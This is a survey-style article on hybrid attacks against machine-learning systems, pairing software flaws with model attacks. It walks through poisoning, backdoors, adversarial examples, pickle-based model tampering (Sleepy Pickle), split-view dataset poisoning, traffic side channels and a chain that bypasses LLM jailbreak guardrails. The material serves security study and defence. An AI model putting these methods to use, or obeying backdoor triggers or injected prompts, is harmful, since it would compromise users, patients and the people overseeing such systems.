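# Hybrid attacks on machine-learning systems: how ordinary software flaws and attacks on models are combined

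## What a hybrid attack is and how one flaw supplies the access another needs

A hybrid attack on a machine-learning system combines a system flaw with a model attack. A system flaw is an ordinary security vulnerability in a program, a network connection or a configuration. For example, a camera may send its pictures unencrypted, or a file store may let any visitor overwrite its contents. A model attack exploits what the trained model learned or what it outputs. Either can be nearly useless alone. To make a detector miss a person, an attacker needs both an alteration that fools the detector and a way to get that alteration into the camera's pictures.

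Hybrid attacks combine system flaws with attacks on models, which different specialists study. Computer security practitioners have looked for system flaws for decades, often through penetration tests, which are authorised, time-limited attempts to break into a system within an agreed scope. Attacks on models belong to a younger field, adversarial machine learning. In its taxonomy of that field, the US standards agency NIST (2025) acknowledges that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack, but it covers only attacks on models and leaves the rest to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies.

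### One camera, from training data to alarm

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a warehouse has a camera at its fence, with software that detects people at night and sounds an alarm. The developers start with training data, tens of thousands of photographs in which annotators have outlined every person. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into scores, until the outputs match the annotations well enough.

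An attacker who can add or change photographs or annotations at this stage can carry out poisoning, which means altering training data to change what the model learns. Some poisoning only makes the model worse. A more careful attacker plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger appears in the input. In the warehouse example, the trigger might be a yellow umbrella. The detector would miss any intruder carrying the umbrella but find others as reliably as before, so testing it on ordinary photographs would not reveal the backdoor.

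When training ends, the program saves a model file, which holds the weights, a description of the model's structure and sometimes code. Many Python projects use pickle, Python's object storage format, and a pickle can run code when a program loads it. Most developers start from a model file downloaded from a model registry, such as Hugging Face, and retrain it on their own pictures. The file may then go through several conversions before it reaches the warehouse. The same model sometimes behaves differently in two programs or in two converted forms. This is called a differential, and it means that the model may not behave in use as it did when somebody tested it.

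At the warehouse, the camera sends its frames over a network to an inference server, software that loads a model and answers requests with its outputs. (Other products use an on-device model, which runs on the user's phone, so anyone with the phone also has the weights in some form.) Transport encryption protects such a connection, nowadays through TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also secures "https" web addresses. The server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and the two machines agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt the data they exchange and detect any changes made to it on the way. If TLS is missing, or if the camera accepts any certificate without checking it, an attacker can become a man-in-the-middle, who sits between the two machines and can read or change the data.

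Each frame arrives as a compressed file. A vision library decodes it into a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and resizes the grid to the dimensions the model requires. Decoders are complex programs, and a malformed image can trigger a bug in one. In the worst case, the bug allows remote code execution, which means the attacker can run their own code on the machine over a network.

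The model then turns the grid into scores, perhaps 0.93 for "person". Adversarial examples take effect at this step. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. A human viewer may not notice the change. Finally, a few lines of conventional code switch on the siren if the score passes a threshold.

Other attackers want to obtain the model or its data more than to cause a wrong answer. Model extraction means obtaining a model's weights, or a working copy of the model, without permission, either by copying the file or by sending many queries and training an imitation on the answers. Model inversion recovers information about the training data from the model's outputs. Systems built around a language model are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text placed in the model's input makes it follow the attacker's instructions.

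All of these attacks depend on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's structure and weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST also recognises cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the structure but not the weights, or who has data resembling the training data. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces open to any user. White-box attacks serve mainly to measure the worst case. But this ranking applies to an attacker who stays within the access the system is designed to allow, and a system flaw can let the attacker go beyond it.

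### From Schneier's essay to a definition

Stevens and colleagues had looked for exploitable bugs in machine-learning software as early as 2017. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made the general argument for looking beyond the model in a short 2020 essay, *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*. He discussed two famous demonstrations, a 3D-printed turtle that a model classifies as a gun from any angle and a stop sign with a few stickers that a model classifies as a 45 mph speed limit. Schneier asked what would happen if somebody instead broke into the computer and swapped the labels "gun" and "turtle". The software would be unable to detect the swap, which is far easier than designing the turtle and would work just as well on a model that resisted every known adversarial example.

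Schneier compared machine learning to cryptography. Academic cryptanalysts have broken many ciphers on paper, but except in special cases, attackers bypass the cipher because everything around it is much less secure. Schneier expected the same of machine learning. An attacker could steal a model through carefully constructed queries, but it is easier to hack the computer that stores it. "Every ML system is a hybrid of ML software and traditional software," he concluded in the essay, and he expected that most attacks would not target the machine-learning part.

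He still thought model attacks mattered. Someone who sends a strange picture to a classifier is using the system as its makers intended, which is much safer for the attacker than breaking into a network. It may also scale better than hacking, which proceeds one computer at a time. Making models robust would at least close off this easier route.

The essay is a forecast based on analogy and contains no count of incidents. It is also more about choosing between two kinds of attack than about combining them, since an attacker who swaps the labels doesn't need to attack the model.

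Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. They had full access to unnamed, deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, and found that vulnerabilities often came from the way conventional program logic combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models received data they were not built to handle, and making each model more accurate did not fix this. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) likewise argues that any upstream level of a malware detector may fail, and that testing parts in isolation does not capture the robustness of the whole.

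Evtimov and colleagues also compared ways of showing a vision model a false scene. Attackers who can set the pixels directly, as with a cloud service that accepts uploaded images, can replace the whole image. Projecting a fake object onto a road requires a particular setup or expensive equipment. Making a physical adversarial object, such as a printed patch, requires sophisticated knowledge of machine learning and of the model's internals, and in the team's own video experiments the object's effect was inconsistent from frame to frame. They judged that both physical methods take far more resources than replacing the raw image, though they give no measurements.

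A man-in-the-middle who can write to the warehouse's video feed could send yesterday's footage of an empty yard, without needing an adversarial example. An adversarial example becomes worthwhile if a guard also watches the feed, because a slight alteration can defeat the detector and leave the picture looking normal to a person. Subtlety also matters with Schneier's swapped labels, because somebody will investigate once every turtle is classified as a gun. A backdoor is harder to notice because it causes errors only when its trigger is present.

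The term dates from 2024, when Suha Hussain of the security company Trail of Bits defined a hybrid exploit as one that "chains system security issues with model vulnerabilities", such as backdoors and model inversion. The definition appears in the outline of Hussain's talk *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits* (2024) on the BSides Las Vegas page. Hussain gave the talk again later that week, on 11 August, at the DEF CON security conference, and argued that many researchers confine an attack to the model even though models sit in pipelines with many interacting parts. Trail of Bits also uses "hybrid" for its own technique of compromising a model through a malicious pickle file.

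An incubated exploit is a hybrid attack that chains an input-handling bug with a model backdoor. Input-handling bugs are errors in the code that parses a file or message. For example, a parser may accept invalid files, or two parsers may interpret the same file differently. Model files pass through many parsers, so such a bug could let a backdoor in at many points. Hussain sorted the bugs into six categories from language-theoretic security, an approach that treats the set of acceptable inputs as a formal language and looks for vulnerabilities where programs handle that language badly. Hussain's talk describes backdoors built by exploiting such bugs in popular tools. These are a researcher's demonstrations, and the abstract mentions no attack on a running product.

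Hussain's definition allows either the system flaw or the model attack to come first, and both orders occur. Most often the system flaw comes first and makes a model attack possible or easier. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such a chain against a pipeline built on a large language model. The pipeline had two safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make the model produce harmful output. One component rewrote incoming prompts, which tends to destroy the exact wording a jailbreak depends on, and a guardrail model labelled queries safe or unsafe. The researchers bypassed the rewriting component through a code injection flaw and defeated the guardrail with Rowhammer, a hardware attack in which rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in a neighbouring row. The jailbreak then reached the language model unaltered. The researchers present this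 as an end-to-end attack, so all its steps worked together, at least in their own set-up.

Attacks can also work in the opposite order, with a weakness in the model letting an attacker exploit a flaw in the surrounding software. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes a case in which a crafted prompt led the DeepSeek chatbot to output a web page fragment containing a script. If the application that displays the output treats it as trustworthy, the user's browser runs the script. This is an old type of vulnerability called cross-site scripting. Filters that inspect only what users type do not catch the script, because it first appears in the model's answer.

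### What each kind of system flaw supplies

NIST lists six capabilities that attacks on predictive models use: control of the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use, the labels and the source code, and the ability to send queries. It notes which of these each attack requires, but mostly does not cover how an attacker would get them. The table below pairs the access that a system flaw gives with a model attack that requires it.

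| What the flaw supplies | A flaw that could supply it | Model attack that assumes this access |
|---|---|---|
| Reading inputs | Camera feed without TLS | Adversarial examples developed on a stand-in model trained with similar data; model extraction, if the outputs are readable too |
| Writing inputs | Man-in-the-middle on the same feed | Adversarial examples set pixel by pixel; inserting the trigger of an existing backdoor |
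| Reading weights | Model file in an open file store or inside a phone app | White-box adversarial examples; the copied file is itself a model extraction |
| Writing weights | Stolen password for a model registry | A backdoor placed directly in the model |
| Writing training data | Image store that accepts uploads from anyone | Poisoning, including backdoors |
| Controlling the host | Remote code execution through an image decoder | Any of the above, and changes to the training or prediction code |

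The pairings are inferences from what each attack requires. They show which chains are possible, but each chain still needs to be demonstrated before it can be called practical.

NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs, since the attacker must first plant the trigger and then present it. Controlling the later inputs can be easy. In the yellow umbrella example, the intruder only has to walk past the camera with the umbrella, so a single system flaw, a writable image store, is enough.

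The table omits query access because ordinary users of a public service already have it. In larger systems they often do not, because a model deep in a pipeline receives only what earlier components pass on. The code injection flaw in the demonstration by Banerjee and colleagues was valuable because it gave direct access to such a model. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish a remote attacker with black-box queries, a privileged attacker who controls some components or knows the weights, and an attacker with access to the hardware. A remote attacker may become a privileged one, for example by using a crafted query to break a database's access control. One step in an attack can therefore supply the access needed for the next, and the attack may switch between software and model more than once.

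The last row of the table differs from the others because an attacker who controls the host can suppress the alarm directly and has little reason to study the detector, which is Schneier's point again. A model attack can still be useful to that attacker, because a changed model file may remain in service after the administrators have fixed the original flaw, and may spread to every other site that installs the same file. In the rows above, the attacker has only partial access and relies more on the model attack. Someone who can only read the weights cannot alter the warehouse system, but can use them to work out at home what to wear in front of the camera to avoid detection.

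A good argument against white-box attacks in general is that a real attacker does not have the deployed model's internals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on models that detect network intrusions, makes this point and adds that such detectors are not built to answer queries from outsiders. A system flaw may supply the missing access. The paper also observes that attackers can make simple changes to their traffic without knowing or querying the model, and that these attacks are more practical. A system flaw does not remove this second objection, so a hybrid attack has to achieve enough beyond what these simpler attacks can to justify its extra steps.

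### What the weights are worth

How much access matters can be seen in a model small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a detector takes three numbers, x = (1, 1, 2), and computes the score

f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = 0.5.

A positive score means "person". Here the score is 1 − 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the alarm sounds. Now let the attacker change each input by at most 0.2. With the weights in hand, the best choice is immediate: move every input against the sign of its weight. The first weight is positive, so the first input goes down to 0.8. The second is negative, so the second input goes up to 1.2, and the third input goes down to 1.8. The new score is

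0.8 − 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.2,

and the alarm stays silent. The score fell by 0.7, which is the permitted change, 0.2, times the sum of the weights' sizes, 3.5.

Faint alterations work on images because small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the general argument that if each of n inputs moves by ε and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, each usually stored on a scale of 0 to 255. One step on that scale is about 0.004 of the full range. With an average weight size of 0.01, shifting every value by one step would move the score by almost 6.

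The same method works on a neural network, even though the network is not linear, if its gradient takes the place of the weights. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the score changes with each input. Anyone with the weights can compute it efficiently by backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to work, and named the one-step calculation the fast gradient sign method. One of the networks they tested misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way.

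An attacker without the weights has to estimate the gradient by querying the model. In the textbook method, central differences, the attacker queries the model with one input raised a little, queries it again with that input lowered by the same amount, and divides the difference in score by the distance between the two points. In the small example, setting the first input to 1.1 gives a score of 0.6 and setting it to 0.9 gives 0.4. Dividing the difference of 0.2 by the distance of 0.2 gives the first weight, 1. At two queries per input, one gradient takes six queries for the toy model and 301,056 for the 224 by 224 image. *ZOO* (2017), an early paper on attacks of this type, calculates 536,406 queries for a model with 299 by 299 inputs, at tens of milliseconds each. At 20 milliseconds a query, one gradient for the smaller image would take about an hour and forty minutes, and an attack may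 need hundreds of steps.

An attacker needs far fewer than the naive method's 301,056 queries, because the full gradient isn't necessary. ZOO updates a few input values at a time. *Square Attack* (2019) uses no gradients and instead tries random square-shaped changes to the image, keeping those that help. Against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, it needed an average of 73 queries and a median of 11, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 5% of its range. It succeeded on practically every test image. Any customer of an online service could send that many queries in a minute.

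Newer papers report a wider range of query counts. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, report that attacks take dozens of queries when the service returns confidence scores and thousands when it returns only the winning label. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, write that query attacks on pixels can require thousands of queries per image even with scores. Their own method, which produces natural-looking images instead of adding faint noise, used 720 queries per image and reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%. They also tested attacks that craft the image on a stand-in model without querying the target. The strongest of these reduced accuracy to 17.7%, but with worse image quality. An attacker with no access to the target can therefore still be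 effective, although success depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the target.

The value of a leaked model file to an attacker depends on how freely the system answers queries. A public service that returns exact scores already gives away most of the advantage. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system, so they suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Dashtbani and colleagues propose randomly distorting the confidence scores, which misleads a search that follows them but leaves the winning label unchanged. Both measures make it harder to attack through queries, but neither stops an attacker who has copied the weights and can run the search on a private machine, making as many attempts as needed without the target logging them. A readable model file is therefore most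 useful against a system that doesn't answer outsiders, such as the warehouse detector.

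## Unprotected connections: inputs and training data read or altered in transit

The secrecy and integrity of a TLS connection depend on the server proving its identity. If the warehouse camera agrees on encryption keys with an attacker posing as the inference server, the attacker can read every picture the camera sends.

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a study of security flaws in robots, describes two checks that a client uses to confirm a server's identity. A certificate authority that the client trusts must have issued the server's certificate, and the certificate must name the host that the client meant to reach. Without the second check, an attacker could use a valid certificate for an unrelated domain. The study found that a robot's companion software made neither check, because the function responsible returned "true" for every certificate and hostname. Anyone able to intercept the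 traffic could read and change the software's exchanges with the cloud, including login tokens. This mistake is easy to overlook because the software works just as well without the checks.

Many apps send data without encryption. *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (2025) names this as the main cause of insecure connections in mobile apps, and also lists faulty uses of TLS, such as expired or revoked certificates. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found three apps with settings that allow unencrypted HTTP. Android has blocked such traffic by default since version 9, so the developers must have overridden the default. One app made explicit exceptions for its own server and for a domain owned by Amazon. These settings do not prove that any health data was sent unencrypted.

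### Altered scans in a hospital

Operators often leave encryption off inside an organisation's own network because they regard the network as safe. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption in a working hospital, with its permission. Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network in which scanners send images to a central server and radiologists retrieve them.

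The team waited at night until the cleaning staff opened the doors of the radiology department. They connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, between the CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network, and hid it under a floor panel. This took 30 seconds. The Pi passed traffic through without having its own network address, and the team could control it over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

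They then scanned a medical dummy. The workstation sent the scan over the network twice, once in cleartext to an internal web viewer and once over TLS to the storage server. To the team's surprise, the TLS traffic was also in cleartext, and Mirsky and colleagues do not explain why. TLS 1.2, the version in use, has optional modes that detect changes without encrypting the data, so an attacker who can read a connection may not be able to alter it undetected. But the copy sent to the web viewer had no protection. Within ten minutes, the Pi had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members from unencrypted web logins.

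Mirsky and colleagues used generative adversarial networks to alter scans convincingly. One neural network, the generator, produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The team trained one pair of networks to add lung cancer and another to remove it. Each generator receives a cube cut from the scan, 32 points along each side, with the middle blanked out, and fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The generator that adds cancer was trained only on nodules at least 10 mm across, so it fills the gap with a large nodule. The one that removes cancer was trained on harmless nodules under 3 mm and fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue. The software then adds noise to match the scanner's and pastes the cube back into the scan.

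The whole process is automatic, which matters because a radiologist may read a scan minutes after the scanner produces it, leaving no time to edit it by hand. A cruder automatic method, pasting in a ready-made tumour, did not work. One radiologist identified all ten scans altered this way, but also mistook three genuine scans for fakes.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans, of which 70 were altered and 30 authentic. They read the first 80 without knowing about the attack. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans showed cancer added by the software, and found none in 94% of those whose cancer the software had removed from the scan. The team then told them about the attack and asked them to look for it in the remaining 20 scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with removed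 cancer.

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives somewhat different ones, 99.2% and 95.8% before the warning and 70% and 90% after it. In both sets, the warning helped against added tumours, partly because one radiologist noticed a telltale pattern, but hardly helped against removed ones.

The team also tested a cancer-screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017. According to the paper's introduction, the model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered, but the detailed results show 56 errors in 60 cases. The model reported cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had tumours added, but it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 from whose scans the software had removed it.

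CT-GAN differs from the faint adversarial examples of the previous section because the altered scan looks like a real scan of a sick or healthy patient. The model's answer fits the image it received, and people make the same mistake, so training the model to resist small perturbations would not help much. A digital signature added by the scanner and checked by the viewing software would help. The standard file format for medical images supports such signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS use them.

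The team demonstrated the steps of this attack separately. They intercepted scans of a dummy in the hospital, but the altered scans that the radiologists and the model read came from a public dataset. Nobody diagnosed a patient from a scan that had passed through the Pi. The hospital's PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Some of the systems could not encrypt at all. This evidence covers one supplier in 2019 and does not establish how many hospitals encrypt their scans now.

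### Camera feeds in robots and cars

The connection between a camera and the computer beside it is often a short cable that few people think of as a network. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, placed a small Linux board in such a connection. The board reads each raw image from a USB camera, adds a perturbation and passes the result to the computer, which recognises the board as an ordinary camera. The attacker does not need to break into the computer's operating system.

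The perturbation is universal, meaning the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every frame. To find it, Wu and colleagues went through a set of sample images many times, adjusting the pattern at each image in the direction given by the detector's gradient. The pattern can make the detector report objects that are not there or, if adjusted in the opposite direction, miss real ones. They made the adjustments smaller after each pass so that later images did not undo the effect of earlier ones.

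The researchers computed a pattern from 30 seconds of video of one map in a driving simulator, then tested it on that map and six others. After 100 passes, the detector, a version of the widely used YOLO, reported an average of 346 objects per frame on the first map and between 25 and 100 on the others. The pattern therefore worked in places and weather it had not been computed for, though less well. These figures are for false objects in simulated video, whereas an intruder at the warehouse would want real objects to disappear. The attack also requires the detector's weights, so a full chain needs a way to read the model and a way to write to the camera's feed.

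In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) imagined a thief who wants a car to stop safely. Sending braking commands directly is difficult because modern cars shield the network that carries them. The thief instead breaks into a less protected component on the car's Ethernet network and becomes a man-in-the-middle between the camera and the driver-assistance software. To make the software brake, Peri and Wool inserted pictures of real stop signs and red lights into the camera feed, so they didn't need the model's weights.

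The test car's camera used GigE Vision, a standard protocol that sends uncompressed images without encryption. Each frame takes 263 packets of pixels, plus one packet at the start and another at the end. In the simplest attack, the tool stops the camera, sends complete fake frames and then restarts it. A subtler version leaves the camera running and sends a few forged packets just before the real ones arrive, which replaces a horizontal stripe of the picture. In the least visible version, the tool copies a stripe from the previous frame and adds only a fake sign, so the rest of the picture looks normal.

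Software that looked for sudden changes between frames caught the complete fakes. When only the sign was fake, it did no better than guessing on a large public set of driving videos. Peri and Wool ran a standard object detector on the altered video and took a detected sign as evidence that a car would stop. They did not make the car itself brake in response to a fake sign.

They also devised a defence that works with existing cameras. For each frame, it sets the camera to a random width, either the maximum or a few pixels narrower. A complete fake frame is detectable if its width is wrong. A forged stripe of the wrong width makes each row of pixels start in the wrong place, so the sign slants, may change colour, and usually goes unrecognised.

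Lucky guesses are harmless unless they come in long runs. A car needs at least 2.58 seconds to stop, and the sign must remain visible throughout, which means 52 consecutive frames at 20 frames a second. With only two possible widths, the attacker guesses right with probability p = 1/2, and the average number of frames before a run of 52 correct guesses is

1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p⁵² = 2⁵³ − 2, or about 9 × 10¹⁵.

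At 20 frames a second, that takes about 14 million years. In road tests with eight possible widths, the longest attack to escape detection lasted four frames, and runs of that length had a probability of about 0.2%. Four frames last 0.2 seconds at 20 frames a second, but the camera actually recorded 5 frames a second. Attacks with stripes and single signs lasted 0.15 seconds at most.

The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot see which width the defence has requested. Peri and Wool acknowledge that an attacker who can read the requests only has to prepare one fake for each width and send the right one. The assumption is generous to the defence, because the requests travel unencrypted over the same network and the attack tool already uses that channel to stop and restart the camera. Encrypting and authenticating the connection would remove the problem, but Peri and Wool consider that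 much more complex to install.

### Training data from servers that change hands

A man-in-the-middle on an unencrypted download of training data can also change any picture or label in it. The YOLOv7 vision framework, discussed in a later section, linked to a dataset over plain HTTP, and model updates fetched over HTTP carry a similar risk. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) mention tampering in transit but did not test it, noting that it could only make their attacks more successful. They studied the easier method of becoming the server's legitimate owner.

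Publishers of very large image datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, because distributing the pictures themselves would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list. Meanwhile, some of the domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different data.

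TLS does not protect against an attacker who buys an expired domain that a dataset links to. A certificate proves that the server controls the domain, not that the domain still has the same owner, and Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for the expired domains they bought. They calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its approximately 400 million captioned images.

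To find out whether people still downloaded these old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their servers returned only error messages, so they tested the effect of poisoning separately, on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way. Attempts to make a filter label a harmless picture as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time. The experiments showed that each step worked separately, but for ethical reasons the researchers did not combine them in a live attack.

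Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In one dataset, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found nothing suspicious in LAION-400M, but they could check only a sample of its domains with altered images.

A user can detect substituted pictures if the publisher supplies a cryptographic hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after the team warned their maintainers. But strict checks also reject pictures with harmless changes, and websites constantly resize and recompress their pictures. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably since its release the year before. A strict check would reject them all, leaving a smaller dataset.

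Datasets that come as complete copies have a different weakness. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month and copies them in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit shortly before the page is copied. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit copied before then stays in the snapshot.

More recent work suggests that an attacker needs less poisoned data than researchers had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise, but 100 documents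 were too few to create this backdoor.

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough to poison both. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies expressed the attacker's task as a percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed is roughly constant, larger models are easier to poison, because a bigger collection of text has more places to insert them.

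Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a mild form of harm, partly because it is easy to measure during training. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, so a backdoor planted early may not survive until release. A man-in-the-middle can alter any amount of an unencrypted download, so the small number of documents needed matters less to this attacker than to someone who controls only a few web pages. It still helps the man-in-the-middle avoid detection, because 250 changed documents are harder to notice than a million.

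### What encryption leaves visible

Even a correctly encrypted connection reveals when each message passes and how long it is. The ciphers commonly used with TLS add a fixed number of bytes, so an eavesdropper can work out the size of the original message from the size of the encrypted one. This matters more than usual with chatbots, because they generate text in tokens (words or parts of words) and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. An eavesdropper can then observe a sequence of lengths and pauses that depends on the answer.

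McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted packets reveal the subject of a conversation. They put 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 commercial models, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the packet sizes and timing alone. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that are flagged).

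An internet provider or government would be looking for rare conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of these without a single false alarm, again for 17 models. They extrapolate this from only 11,716 background questions. At 20% recall, one false alarm among those questions would reduce the precision from 100% to about 19%. They advise caution with these figures, but also point out that a real eavesdropper could collect more training data and observe the same person repeatedly.

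Providers can add random padding to each message, send several tokens together or insert dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, one of the most exposed models. Each lowered the classifier's score by only about 3 to 5 percentage points, from roughly 98%. Sending five or more tokens together worked much better for most other models. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced countermeasures between August and October 2025, while some other providers declined or did not reply.

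McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, used a language model to reconstruct whole conversations from the encrypted traffic of medical and legal applications. They recovered about 70% of the information on average, despite the defences then in place. Faster methods of generating text can also leak information. Schneier (2026), in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, reproduces the abstract of a study of speculative decoding, in which a system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. Easy passages yield more correct guesses, so the pattern of the traffic depends on the text. The study's attack was right between 24% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the decoding method, compared with 2% for random guessing, even with the models set to vary their answers.

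Traffic analysis can reveal which model a service runs, without altering any data or exploiting a weakness in what the model learned. If the model is openly available, an attacker can then download the same weights and prepare a white-box attack in private. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten openly available models and identified the model correctly in 97.7% of cases. They did not go on to prepare a white-box attack, and their classifier only had to choose among ten models it had already seen, all running on the team's own server. A commercial service could be running any of thousands of models, or a version that its owner has retrained.

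## Model files that run code or change the model as they load

A pickle file is in effect a small program, and Python rebuilds the stored model by running it. An attacker who can alter the file, for example by intercepting an unencrypted download, can add instructions that attack the computer loading it or that change only the model.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle can store almost any Python object because it records the steps for making the object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe the interpreter that carries out these steps, the Pickle Machine. It keeps its working values on a stack, a pile in which the last value added is the first to come off. To restore one table of the warehouse detector's weights, the machine might do the following:

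1. Import a Python function by name, in this case one that builds tables of weights, and put it on the stack.
2. Put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the table's dimensions and the location of its numbers.
3. Take the function and its arguments off the stack, call the function, and put the finished table on the stack.
4. Attach the table to the object that represents the model.
5. Stop, and return the object on top of the stack to the program that opened the file.

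The file supplies the function's name in step 1, and the Pickle Machine will import nearly any function available to Python, so an attacker can name one that runs operating system commands. Python calls that function in step 3, with all the program's permissions, before the program has received a model to inspect. The attack doesn't require a bug in Python, because pickle normally works by calling functions.

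Security researchers have warned about this publicly since 2011. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) write in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning frameworks, still made pickle its official model format in 2018. They say developers accept the risk because pickle files are compact and can hold complex objects.

### Changing the model in memory

Malicious code may achieve little on an unfamiliar machine, because the victim may open the file in a sandbox, with few privileges and behind a firewall that blocks outgoing connections. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) presents a hybrid attack, Sleepy Pickle, that avoids these obstacles by targeting the model. While the file loads, the added code overwrites some of the weights in memory or replaces the functions that handle the model's inputs and outputs.

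In the first demonstration, Trail of Bits made GPT-2-XL, an older language model, give dangerous medical advice. The team adapted ROME, a method for editing individual facts in a language model, to compute a small change to the weights that made the model treat the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu as fact, while keeping its other knowledge. The pickle file contained the original weights and a short piece of code that applied the change during loading. Such an addition can make up less than 0.1% of the file. The code applied the change only if the computer's time zone matched, so a tester in another region could load the same file and find nothing wrong.

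The other two demonstrations replaced the model's functions. In one, the new function recorded the private data that users submitted and returned all of it when an input contained a secret word. An attacker could collect the data from a meeting-summary service by submitting a document containing that word. A firewall would not stop this, because the data leaves through the service's normal output. In the other demonstration, the new function added malicious links to summaries of web pages.

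Trail of Bits points out that comparing the stored model with the original would not reveal these changes, because they happen only in memory. A user who has the cryptographic hash of a clean copy could detect the added code by hashing the whole file, but this does not help if the attacker is the publisher.

Trail of Bits had already mentioned tampering with weights as a possible attack in *Never a dill moment* (2021), which introduced Fickling, a tool for analysing and modifying pickle files. The second part of Trail of Bits' 2024 article describes a variant, Sticky Pickle, which copies its code into later versions of the model and disguises it from scanners. The Sleepy Pickle demonstrations run from loading the file to the altered output. They assume that the victim has obtained the file, and the next section covers how that can happen.

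### One file that two programs read as different models

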